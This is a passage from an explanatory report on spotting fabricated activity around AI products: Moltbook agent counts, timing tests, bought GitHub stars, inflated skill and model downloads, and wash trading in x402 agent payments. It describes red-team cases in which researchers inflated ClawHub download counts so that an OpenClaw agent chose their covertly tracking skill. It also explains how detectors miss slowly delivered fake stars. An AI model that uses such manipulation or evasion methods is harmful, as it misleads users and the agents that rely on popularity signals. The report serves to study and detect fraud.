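With 1,000 records, the chi-squared statistic is about 0.2, far below the 5% threshold of 15.5. With a million records, it is about 225, well over the threshold. Data with the same small departure start to fail the test at about 69,000 records, and a change to a chatbot's standing instructions could easily cause a departure that small. Golbeck declined to run significance tests on the social networks because large samples make even small departures significant.

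*Benford's Law as a Distributional Prior for Post-Training Quantization* encountered the problem with OPT-1.3B, a language model whose weights depart only slightly from the law but still fail the chi-squared test. It instead tested whether each digit's frequency was within a chosen percentage of its expected value. In the example above, leading digit 1 is 1.7% too common and 2 is 2.8% too rare, so a tolerance of 5% would accept both, however many records there were. The same tolerance would reject data in which more than about 3.5% of records came from bots with evenly spread leading digits, because 9 would be too common.

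Someone still has to decide how large a departure from the law to tolerate. To choose sensibly, they need to know how far genuine records from similar products depart from it, and nobody seems to have published that for AI usage.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. The site drew worldwide attention after agents wrote manifestos against humanity and founded a religion about crustaceans. By 1 February it reported over 1.5 million registered agents, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*.

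The security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in code sent to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site lacked the access rules that should have restricted this key, so anyone could use it to read and change everything in the database. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners of agents, one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how quickly someone could register agents. It also had no way to check that an agent was AI, so a person could post as one with a simple web request.

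Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, had added to the total himself. eWeek reports that he said he registered 500,000 accounts using a single agent, while *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) puts the number at 1 million. If those accounts stayed in the count, his test made up between a third and two thirds of it.

Wiz described the site as largely humans operating fleets of bots, and Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, repeated the company's average of 88 agents per person. That average is probably misleading. Registering an agent took one web request, and a human verified it afterwards by email and a post on X (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026, *Form Without Function*). An agent that nobody verified might have no owner. In public data collected from the site on 2 February, Luo, Zhang and colleagues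 (2026, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*) found that only 20,894 of about 1.6 million registered agents had ever posted. Of those, 17,745 had a linked X account, close to the number of owners Wiz found. In the data of *MoltGraph* (2026), one X account had 2,328 agents, but no other account had more than four. Most owners therefore probably ran one agent or a few, and most of the 1.5 million were empty registrations.

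The gap persisted in March, when Meta bought Moltbook. The site claimed 2.8 million agents at the time, of which just under 200,000 had verified owners, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*.

The empty registrations were fabricated activity in the sense that the site presented them as autonomous agents. But there is no evidence that Moltbook created them, and the total may have been an accurate count of rows in its database. Digit tests could not have exposed the problem, because the total was a single number. The leaked list of owners exposed it. A much simpler check of public data could have done so too, since it showed that about 1.3% of registered agents had posted.

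### Two readings of irregular timing

It was also unclear how many of the agents that did post were acting on their own. Two studies looked for an answer in the intervals between an account's actions, using the coefficient of variation:

CV = s / m

where s is the standard deviation of the intervals and m is their mean. A perfect clock scores 0. Actions at random moments, with a constant average rate, score about 1. Bursts of activity separated by long silences score more than 1.

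Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, started from OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent to check the site. Li took the timer to run every four hours or more, and reasoned that an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a human prompting it at odd moments would disturb the rhythm. Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure and took a high score as a sign of automation.

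| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 27 January to 10 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | The 100 most active that were still active at the end |
| Actions timed | Posts only | Posts and comments together |
| Irregular if | CV is above 1.0 | CV is 0.7 or more |
| Share irregular | 54.8% | 99% |
| Interpretation | Humans influenced the agents | Software ran the accounts |
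| Check against known cases | None, though Li used an outage as a substitute | None |

The conclusions can both be true. A person can write a script that posts thousands of times without any AI agent deciding what to do, and that account would be both automated and directed by a human. But the same high score can't be evidence of human prompting in one study and of automation in the other unless something else distinguishes the cases.

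Zerhoudi and colleagues' evidence of automation comes mostly from speed. Their busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, and 26% of all intervals in the sample were shorter than a second, which is too fast for a human to type. The irregular timing adds little evidence, since an agent on a perfect schedule can produce it. An agent that runs every 30 minutes and makes ten comments five seconds apart each time scores about 2.9 for irregularity. The sample also consisted of the most active accounts out of more than 120,000, so it doesn't show how ordinary agents behaved.

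Li's interpretation is harder to defend because agents don't post at every check. If an agent posts with probability p at each check, its intervals have a coefficient of variation of √(1 − p), which is below 0.5, Li's threshold for an autonomous agent, only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its checks. An agent that posts at one check in four scores 0.87 with no human involved, which puts it in Li's ambiguous group.

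Changes to the site could push such agents above 1.0. Using archived copies of Moltbook's instructions, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February the site shortened the heartbeat interval from four hours to 30 minutes. This happened in the middle of Li's study. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five days would score about 1.2, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced.

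Li had no list of agents that humans were known to have prompted. Neither the content of the posts nor the owners' X profiles showed a significant association with the timing categories, so Li relied mainly on an outage after the security breach to validate them. All agents had to log in again when the site restarted. Of those that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (the figure Li gives here), and Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first.

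There are several problems with this check:

- The outage itself makes regular agents look irregular. Twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours give a score above 1.4. Agents that returned quickly had probably posted before the outage, so their records would contain the gap, and the method as Li describes it removes only intervals shorter than a second.
- Li also writes that autonomous agents resumed posting before human operators did, and treats the resulting rise in regular timing as further support. The method would then have passed whichever group came back first.
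- The length of the outage is uncertain. Li calls it 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. They also include 2 February, when, by Li's own count, four very active accounts posted 101 comments.

The 54.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of human influence, though Li may still be right about the agents behind the famous posts, some of which may well have had human authors. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) used posting patterns and profiles from nearly the same dates to estimate that 15–20% of active posters had some human steering, but it had no ground truth either. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) nonetheless cites Li's measure as the motivation for using regular timing as evidence of automation in online markets.

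Agents that researchers run themselves are better evidence, because the researchers know they are automated. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded the web requests of several such agents and found that the intervals between requests were short and consistent for Claude but varied widely for ChatGPT and AutoGen, a Microsoft system for building agents. Irregular timing alone therefore doesn't show that a user is human. These intervals fell within single browsing sessions, so they don't give an error rate for posts made hours apart.

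On other AI products, as with agent payments, machine-like timing can come from a genuine customer, such as a company that has a model summarise its email at seven every morning. Timing tests might still separate scheduled use from use by people, but someone first has to measure their error rate. A first measurement could use Moltbook, where *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on a 20-minute schedule. Each completed about 400 sessions in a week, compared with the 504 an unbroken schedule would have produced. Applying Li's thresholds to those agents' posts would show how often the method mistakes a scheduled agent for a human because of ordinary technical interruptions.

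## Can bought stars and fake downloads be recognised from account behaviour?

An outsider can examine GitHub stars one by one, with the account and time of each, whereas Moltbook's 1.5 million was a single number. Sellers of stars need accounts to deliver them, and reusing accounts for many customers is cheaper than creating new ones for each order. Investigators can look for that reuse in the public records of stars, but download counts seldom come with such records.

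### The market for stars

In July 2024, He and colleagues found seven online shops that sold stars for $0.10 to $1.62 each. Most promised delivery within a week, and some within hours.

Other stars come from real people. For *Understanding Promotion-as-a-Service on GitHub*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2020) joined Chinese chat groups whose members star each other's projects. The largest had more than 1,020 members. Members requested promotion for about 20 projects every day, and 20 to 30 members typically confirmed that they had helped. A website called GitStar ran a similar exchange and kept a public record of who still owed a star in return.

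Stars can impress investors and help an AI project reach GitHub's Trending page, where developers look for new software. Individual developers benefit too. Du and colleagues found Chinese job advertisements that required applicants to own a project with at least 100 stars.

### How StarScout finds suspicious accounts

Hao He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on a public log of GitHub events from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two patterns.

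With the first, the low-activity signature, StarScout flags an account if its whole public record is one star and at most one other action, in the same repository (a project's page and files) on the same day. Merchants' throwaway accounts fit this pattern, but so do the accounts of people who sign up, star a project and never come back. StarScout therefore keeps the flag only if at least 50 such accounts starred the same repository. The cutoff is 50 because merchants often set a minimum order of 50 stars, although one of the seven shops accepted orders for 20.

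The second pattern is lockstep behaviour, in which the same group of accounts acts on the same targets within short time windows. Four parameters define it:

- n, the minimum number of accounts in the group, which StarScout sets at 50.
- m, the minimum number of repositories, set at 10.
- Δt, the length of the time window, set at 30 days.
- ρ, which determines how many of the accounts must star each repository within its window, set at 0.5.

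A group qualifies if every repository r in it has a start time t_r such that

(number of the group's accounts that starred r between t_r and t_r + Δt) ≥ ρ × n

StarScout's settings require at least ten repositories that each received at least 25 stars from the same group of accounts within 30 days. Each repository has its own 30-day window, so a group that serves one customer in March and another in June can still fit the pattern.

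If n and m are both 3, with ρ and Δt at their usual values, each repository needs stars from at least two accounts (rounded up from 1.5).

| Account | Repository x | Repository y | Repository z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 March | 10 April | No star |
| b | 5 March | No star | 2 June |
| c | 20 August | 12 April | 4 June |

Accounts a and b starred x two days apart, a and c did the same for y, and b and c did the same for z. The group therefore qualifies, even though no repository has stars from all three accounts within the window. c's August star on x doesn't count because it falls outside the window. If c had starred z on 20 July instead of 4 June, the two stars on z would be 48 days apart and the group would not qualify. Three real developers could easily produce this table by chance, which is why StarScout requires much larger groups.

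Checking every possible group on GitHub would take far too long. StarScout instead uses a search method that Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, developed to find fake Likes on Facebook. They reasoned that Facebook's security made accounts hard to obtain, so spammers had to use the same few to Like many pages. In GitHub terms, the search works as follows:

1. It starts with some repositories and a time window for each.
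2. It keeps the repositories fixed and moves each window to where it captures the most accounts and stars.
3. It keeps the windows fixed and replaces a repository if another one matches all the same accounts and adds more stars.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until neither improves the group.

No step can make the group worse, so the search always ends. But it can stop at a group that is only the best among similar ones and miss a larger group. StarScout reduces this risk by starting from many repositories. It also divides the data into overlapping six-month periods to keep the search manageable, so a group that promotes only nine repositories in any six months would go undetected.

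### Who bought the stars?

A repository can have fake stars without its owner having bought any. Hao He and colleagues found that many very popular projects had a few, probably because fake accounts star famous projects to look normal. They therefore count a repository as having run a campaign only if, in at least one month, it received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes must also make up more than 10% of all the stars it ever received.

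| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fake stars | 6.0 million | 3.81 million |
| Repositories | 26,254 | 18,617 |
| Share of repositories already deleted | 70% | 90% |
| Share of sampled accounts already deleted | 19% | 57% |

The widely quoted figure of 6.0 million therefore includes more than 2 million stars that He and colleagues don't attribute to a campaign by the repository. Most of the campaigns were recent. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had run a campaign.

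The filter protects popular projects from false accusations but also lets them buy some stars without being flagged. If an AI project goes viral and gains 600 genuine stars in a month, it can buy 500 more and the fakes will be only 45% of that month's total. A project with 20,000 genuine stars can add 1,500 bought ones and stay below the 10% limit.

Most of the flagged repositories weren't AI projects. The deleted ones often had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and many were probably traps that installed malware. He and colleagues classified several hundred of the 1,783 repositories that were still online. AI projects made up 16.6%, the largest group apart from spam and malware, and many of them were code for academic papers or startup products.

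That ranking depends on how the team chose the repositories. They classified every one that had reached the Trending page or had a published software package, but only a random sample of the others. AI projects made up 32% of the Trending group and 15% of the random sample. Tutorials and demonstrations made up 20% of the random sample. Weighting each group by its real size puts tutorials slightly ahead of AI projects, at about 17% against 15 or 16%. Some of the tutorials are about AI, so either category could be the larger. These shares suggest that fewer than 300 surviving AI projects had a suspected campaign in five and a half years.

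Buying stars also seems to be a poor investment. He et al. used a regression to predict each repository's new genuine stars from the genuine and fake stars it gained in earlier months. Gaining 1% more fake stars in one month predicted about 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after that. After two months, it predicted about 0.04% fewer. By comparison, gaining 1% more genuine stars predicted 0.36% more the following month, and the effect stayed positive.

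The regression can't show that fake stars caused either change. As He and colleagues point out, an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that people lose interest in. The regression also counts a star as genuine whenever StarScout did not flag it. If some bought stars arrived late from accounts that StarScout missed, they would look like new public interest, so the regression may overstate even the small initial benefit.

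### How far to trust StarScout's accusations

StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in the Stargazer Ghost Network, a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. These figures probably overstate how well it detects fake stars in general, because the comparison included only repositories with more than 50 stars from suspicious accounts, which left out smaller orders. A criminal network that promotes hundreds of repositories also leaves a much clearer lockstep pattern than a startup that buys stars once.

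He and colleagues could not measure false positives directly, so they checked how many flagged repositories and accounts no longer existed. The disappearance rates in the table are far above those for random comparison groups (5.0% for repositories and 3.5% for accounts). If honest repositories that StarScout flagged by mistake disappear at the ordinary rate of 5%, no more than about 10% of the flagged repositories can be honest. The same calculation for accounts gives a much weaker limit of about 45%.

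Deletion is imperfect evidence that a repository's stars were fake, however. GitHub removes repositories for malware and copyright violations, and owners can delete their own. Suppose hundreds of teenagers open accounts just to star a game cheat, StarScout flags the stars as fake, and GitHub then removes the repository for copyright reasons. StarScout would be wrong, but the deletion would count as evidence that it was right. Repositories with fake stars can also escape deletion. The team found malicious repositories that had lost all their stars but remained online, presumably because GitHub had removed only the fake accounts.

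The deletion rates are even weaker evidence about AI projects. He et al. could classify only repositories that still existed, so GitHub had not removed any of the AI projects they identified. If 10% of all flagged repositories were honest, almost all the honest ones would be among the survivors. They classified a random sample of the survivors by hand and found that 31% were spam or malware, but nobody has checked how many of the others bought their stars.

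An honest AI project could plausibly be flagged. A viral AI tool may attract people new to GitHub who open an account to star it and then leave. A teacher who asks 50 students to star the ten repositories used in a course would produce a perfect lockstep group. A rival could also buy stars for the project to embarrass it.

He and colleagues write that StarScout's evidence alone can't justify disciplinary action, which would usually require private information such as IP addresses. They note that even if the program were right about 99% of repositories, it would wrongly flag about 180. They therefore avoided naming repositories that weren't obviously malicious and did not report them to GitHub individually.

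StarScout also misses several kinds of fake star. If the kind of exchange group that Du and colleagues joined gives a project 20 to 30 stars, the total is below the cutoff of 50. The group's members are real developers with varied histories, so they don't match the low-activity signature either. A merchant can also evade the lockstep signature by spreading 100 stars evenly over five months, because that delivers only about 20 in any 30 days and the signature requires 25.

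Du and colleagues used a different approach that could catch some of these. They created a repository, ordered 1,023 stars and forks (copies of a project made by other users) for it, and traced the accounts that delivered them. They trained a classifier on these known promoters, and it flagged 63,872 more suspected ones. They report a score of 99.1% on their labelled data, on a measure that combines missed promoters and false alarms. But the honest examples were accounts the team had picked for their good reputation, and telling these from paid promoters is easier than judging an ordinary account with little history. Buying stars would also have funded the merchants, so He and colleagues chose not to do it.

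### Fake downloads that attracted real users

ClawHub is a public library of "skills", add-ons that teach the OpenClaw agent new tasks. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published a skill there that promised to help people think like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that the skill actually showed users a harmless message saying they had been hacked. O'Reilly wrote in a notice, preserved in Playbooks' *What Would Elon Do?*, that the original version also sent an anonymous signal each time it ran so that he could count executions.

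O'Reilly told The Stack that he had raised the skill's download count to more than 4,000. The site did not limit how often someone could request a download or check whether repeated requests came from the same person. The skill went to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

By March, ClawHub limited repeated downloads, but researchers at the security company Silverfort found a way to reach the download counter that bypassed the limits. They published a skill for managing email and calendars, with hidden code that reported the username and domain of whoever ran it. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how they added more than 20,000 false downloads, which put the skill first in its category within minutes. Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. When the team asked an OpenClaw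 agent to find a suitable skill, it chose theirs and cited its high score, which depended partly on downloads. ClawHub fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

The 3,900 runs are not a count of users, because one agent can run a skill many times. Silverfort also didn't publish an identical skill with an honest download count, so we don't know how many people would have installed the skill without the fake downloads. Presumably few would have, since it would have had no downloads and no reputation.

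Criminals have also used fake popularity to promote malicious software. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank them above legitimate ones. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. It topped the site's trending list before Hugging Face removed it for containing malware.

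HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) judges that the repository's likes and downloads were both almost certainly inflated. Its main evidence is that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository (98.5%) had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't report how common such names are among ordinary Hugging Face accounts, so the test's false-positive rate is unknown, but 98.5% would be a remarkable share for genuine users. The downloads had no names attached, so nobody outside Hugging Face could examine them in the same way.

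Comparing download and install counts may help when neither includes names. SecureClaw's *What would Elon do*, an outside listing of O'Reilly's skill, shows 4,501 downloads but only 3 installs. The install count may well be too low, since developers in seven countries had downloaded the skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, left ClawHub's install counts out of their analysis because the site undercounts them. Before treating such a gap as evidence of fakery, an investigator would need to know the usual ratio of downloads to installs for honest skills. A lack of stars and comments is no better a warning sign, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills had neither.

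### Why honest download counts are noisy

Even without fraud, a download count is a poor measure of how many people use something. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including requests from software. Developers often set up automated builds that reinstall and test their program after every change. A team that runs 50 such builds a day, each on four versions of its program, can generate 200 downloads a day, or 73,000 a year, without anyone using the model.

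Automated downloads inflate counts on a large scale. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, use an old model called OPT-125M in their automated tests, so it keeps gaining downloads although hardly anyone uses it. Automated tests also inflate downloads on PyPI and npm, the main repositories of Python and JavaScript packages. Both also have mirrors, servers that copy whole collections of packages, so even a package with no users can collect downloads.

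Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and serve a million customers with it. The error can therefore differ greatly between models. Lambert and Brand expect automated downloads to inflate the figures most for small models, which are convenient for testing. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had about as many downloads as all the models of six competing organisations combined. Some of that popularity is surely real, but it's impossible to tell how much from the download count alone.

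Researchers have tried several ways to filter out the noise:

| Study | What it removes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Repeat downloads by the same user on the same day, models with fewer than 200 downloads, and, in some analyses, downloads of models more than a year old | Automated downloads of new models by many users |
| Lambert and Brand | Unusual spikes in a model's daily downloads, up to July 2025 | Steady automated downloads |
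| *Learning From the Best* | The 1% of models with the most downloads | Automated downloads of all other models |

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had the strongest data because some of the team worked at Hugging Face and they could use its internal logs. Their one-year limit removes the test downloads of OPT-125M, but it also removes genuine use of older models. They accept this loss because better versions usually appear within a year.

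Lambert and Brand's filter relies on the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. Suppose the middle half of a model's daily downloads lies between 8,000 and 12,000, a range of 4,000. In the usual form of the rule, a multiplier of 2.5 sets the limit at 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000. A launch day with 50,000 genuine downloads would exceed the limit. A bot that adds 3,000 downloads every day would go undetected, because it would raise the whole range and the limit with it. Lambert and Brand also used unfiltered counts from August 2025 onwards, so some of the later growth may come from spikes the filter would have removed. However, they found similar trends in other data, including how often developers build new models from existing ones.

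*Learning From the Best* (2026) studied what makes a model popular and found nearly the same results after excluding the 670 most-downloaded models. This is evidence that the findings didn't depend on a few extreme counts, but it doesn't show which downloads were automated.

None of these filters can distinguish a forger from a busy test server, because both send repeated automated requests, though for different purposes. A search for lockstep behaviour might separate them, since a download seller's accounts would download the files of many unrelated customers within short periods, while a test server would keep requesting the same few files. This search would need a record of who downloaded what and when, which Hugging Face has but does not publish.

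## How much of the recorded payment activity of AI agents is real?

The x402 protocol lets AI agents pay for web requests. It is named after the long-unused web status code 402, "Payment Required", which the seller's server returns along with the price. Unlike download counts, which are anonymous, the public blockchain record of x402 payments identifies the paying and receiving wallets. It also shows the amount and time of each payment, but not what the money bought, who owns the wallets or whether an AI agent was involved.

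*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other pre-signed transfer of USDC, the stablecoin that nearly all buyers use. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers submitted by 30 known intermediaries, called facilitators. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, this reduced the count for September 2025 to June 2026 only slightly, from 140.3 million to 136.7 million, but cut the value from $772 million to $44.1 million. An analyst who skipped this step would overstate the value of x402 payments more than seventeenfold, even if nobody had faked any.

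### Tests that use both sides of a transaction

In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) studied IDEX and EtherDelta, two exchanges where a program on the Ethereum blockchain settles each trade and records both accounts. Trade sizes on both exchanges looked natural, so tests based on trade size would have revealed little. The easiest wash trades to find were self-trades, in which the same account is both buyer and seller.

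To find wash trades among several accounts, researchers drew an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade in a token. They then searched for groups in which every account could be reached from every other by following the arrows. Such groups can arise by chance, so they kept only those that appeared at least 100 times. Within these, they looked for sets of trades that together changed each account's balance by no more than 1% of the average trade size.

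Suppose A sells 120 tokens to B, B sells 120 to C, and C sells 119.5 back to A. A has lost half a token and C has gained half. Both changes are within the margin of about 1.2 tokens, so the method flags all three trades. If C sold back only 110, the method would flag none of them.

Victor and Weintraud found $159 million of wash trading, about half of it self-trades. They call this a lower bound because their limits were strict. They warn that with looser limits, the method could flag a short-term speculator who happened to buy tokens back from the same partner.

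The method also fails when a stranger breaks the circle. This happens on Polymarket, where people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event occurs, because an outsider sometimes takes an order that a wash trader meant for a second wallet. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, therefore dropped the requirement of a closed circle. They reasoned that wash traders tend to close their positions, meaning that they get rid of nearly everything they bought, and deal mostly with others who do the same. Each wallet receives a score:

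xᵢ = ½ (cᵢ + Σⱼ bᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the share of wallet i's volume that comes from markets where it closed a position, bᵢⱼ is the share of its volume traded with wallet j, and xⱼ is j's own score. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other both score 1. A dealer who always closes scores about 0.67 if its customers buy and hold and trade with nobody else. The method flags a trade if both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market.

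Sirolly and colleagues' method flagged about 24% of all shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025, with a peak of nearly 60% in December 2024. Victor and Weintraud's method flagged only about a quarter of that volume. Sirolly and colleagues had no ground truth, so they checked their method on groups of wallets that had sent one another money or had similar names and habits. It flagged 99.9% of the trading within one network of 1,028 wallets and 56% within another, but none within a group of about 1,800 whose central wallet always held some shares back. These figures estimate the method's power only on groups the team chose, and there is no matching false-positive rate.

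Payments need a different version of these tests. Someone who pays a cent for a search result gets data, which isn't recorded on the blockchain, so there is no position to close. Ling and colleagues traced where each payer's money came from and where each seller's money went. A seller has little reason to send its revenue back to whoever funded its customers.

### Following the money on Base

The seller that received the most payments was lnpay, the payment gateway of AIsa, a platform that sells data to agents. One wallet gave 337 others $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay. Of the $415,765 that lnpay received, 98.3% went back to the wallet that had funded the buyers. Ling and colleagues sorted every payment on Base by this kind of evidence.

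| Category | What the records show | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and seller are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | No link found between payer and seller | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Self-payments make up nearly all of the number of fictitious payments. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times, then stopped within two seconds of one another.

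The internal payments are harder to judge because a company might fund all its customers' agents from one account and charge the customers by card. Payments from those agents to the company's own service would then circulate like lnpay's, even though people were using the service. Ling and colleagues therefore count internal payments neither as fake nor as independent adoption. If they treat every group linked only by a shared funder as independent, the fictitious and internal share of payments falls from 85% to 72%.

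By this method, at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million could be genuine. Only $187,861 demonstrably went to a seller in Coinbase's public catalogue from a payer with no known link to that seller. Even that figure is uncertain, because two wallets can have the same owner without any visible connection.

Public trackers rank services by their number of payments, which gives sellers a reason to fake them, and faking them was cheap. Facilitators paid the network fees for all 136.7 million payments, and Ling and colleagues estimate those fees at $356,000 by one method and $143,000 by another. The net cost to whoever funded lnpay's buyers was only $6,917. When Coinbase began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the daily number of payments fell by about 684,000. This suggests that many payments weren't worth even a small fee to the people behind them, although some large operators were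 winding down around the same time.

Payers who bought from catalogued sellers with no known operator were mostly active at certain hours of the day, while payers in the fictitious category paid at a nearly constant rate day and night. If you picked one payer from each group at random, the catalogue buyer would have the stronger daily rhythm about 85% of the time. This difference may disappear if schedules, rather than people, come to prompt most agents.

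### Why the published totals disagree

In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine compared three figures, supposedly for the same 30 days in early 2026. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, citing the protocol's own website. Data from the analytics company Allium showed about $3 million on blockchains. Lucas Shin of Artemis, another analytics company, reduced this to $1.6 million by filtering out wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or cycled funds between addresses.

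The wash filter accounts for only $1.4 million of the $22.4 million difference. Most of the rest probably comes from a mismatch of dates. Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, pairs the $24 million with 75.4 million transactions in 30 days. Vaughn appears to be an AI persona, but the count is specific enough to check. Ling and colleagues found only 25.3 million payments on Base between January and late June 2026, compared with 64.3 million in November 2025 alone. Copper's *Opening bell* attributes 44% of a total of about $52 million, or about $23 million, to wallets that paid themselves that November. The $24 million therefore looks like an old figure made up mostly of self-payments.

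Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in crypto companies, so publishing a low figure seems to go against the firm's interests. But Levine also argues that the infrastructure matters more than the current volume, which suits an investor. Copper, which holds digital assets for institutions, has a similar interest in the market's growth. It estimates genuine payments on Base at about $29 million, well above Ling and colleagues' upper bound.

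Artemis's estimates of the artificial share also vary:

- For December 2025, it judged 48% of transactions and 81% of volume artificial, according to CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*.
- For the 91 days to 7 February 2026, the average was 64% of transactions, with a peak of 90% on one day, according to Jun (2026), in *x402 on Polygon*.
- In January 2026, the share had dropped to the 20% range, according to Four Pillars, the research company that also published Jun's analysis.

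Some of this variation must be real, since the largest self-payment campaign ended in November. But Artemis, a crypto data company, keeps revising its rules and doesn't publish them. Jun explains that projects could try to evade published rules. Without seeing the rules, outsiders can't tell whether a change in the share came from the market or from a revision to the rules.

Jun reports that in the second half of January 2026, Polygon, another blockchain, handled 62% of the transactions that Artemis considered real. Of the payments Jun examined there, 92% (about 1.93 million) came from thirty new wallets. Almost every payment was for exactly one cent and went to the same address, and nearly all the wallets stopped paying around 1 February. Jun suggests the payments could have come from real agents collecting data or from bots inflating a project's numbers. They were worth only about $19,000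 in total, so a few wallets could greatly change the transaction count while barely affecting the value.

The address handled payments for the platform AIsa. On Base, AIsa's buyers got most of their money from a wallet that then received it back. This makes it more plausible that payment activity on Polygon was also inflated, but confirming it would require tracing the money there.

Unlike Artemis, x402watch publishes its rules. x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026) classed 48.9% of volume in the 30 days to 2 May as real. It labelled 5.8% of buyers as suspected wash traders and 11.2% as self-tests. A developer who pays for their own service to check that it works has not fabricated anything, although the payment isn't a sale.

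### How many of the buyers are agents?

Even a genuine purchase may not involve AI, because anyone can write an ordinary script that pays through x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the agents' share for TRM Labs, a company that sells blockchain monitoring and compliance tools. Hodge started with $52.7 million from 198.9 million transactions on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025, then removed payments from wallets to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million, just under half.

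Hodge then applied two tests for agents. The permissive test counted payers as agents if a facilitator submitted their payments, the payments averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer had either paid more than one seller or joined a public registry of agents. Payers who passed this test accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000.

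The requirement that payment amounts vary removes a large share of possible agents. Hodge assumes that an agent explores different services, while a script keeps buying the same thing. Suppose two identical research assistants each make 1,000 searches. One uses a search service that charges a flat one cent, and the other uses a service that charges between one and three cents depending on the answer's length. Only the second assistant can pass, because its search service's prices vary. Flat prices are common. Levine's example of what agents buy is web scraping at $0.01 per query.

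Hodge acknowledges that many agents may be single-purpose and that the test would mistake them for scripts. The true share could therefore be above 7.5%. It could also be below 0.6%, since an ordinary script can use two sellers for months and pay varying prices. The two percentages come from different definitions and are not reliable bounds on the true share.

Each of Hodge's rules can remove honest activity and keep fabricated activity:

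| Rule | Honest activity it can remove | Fabricated activity it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| No self-payments | A developer's test | Payments between two wallets with one owner |
| No bulk flows from one or two payers | A company that pays for all its agents from one wallet | Payments from a large fleet of wallets |
| At least ten buyers | Sales by a new or specialised seller | Sales to ten wallets that the seller controls |
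| Varying amounts | An agent's purchases at a fixed price | A script's payments of random amounts |
| Activity over several months | An agent's work on a short project | A long-running campaign |

With 337 buyers, lnpay's circulating payments would apparently pass the first three rules, which don't depend on who funded the buyers. Honest new sellers can also fail the ten-buyer rule. x402station (2026) found that 84,782 of the 91,581 paid services with recorded use in a 30-day period had at most two payers. Some of those services belong to the same seller, so the share of sellers that would fail Hodge's rule may be lower. x402station, which sells its checks through x402 for a tenth of a cent each, flagged only 19 services and notes that the checks are not proof of wash trading.

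Hodge concludes that "agentic commerce will need agentic compliance", which is close to a description of what TRM Labs sells. The company sells monitoring, so it benefits if customers think most payments are suspicious. Hodge's three screens remove about the same share of value as Ling and colleagues, an academic team, classify as fictitious using a different method. But this agreement is weaker than it looks, because both methods remove the same self-payments from November 2025.

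### Has anyone measured the errors?

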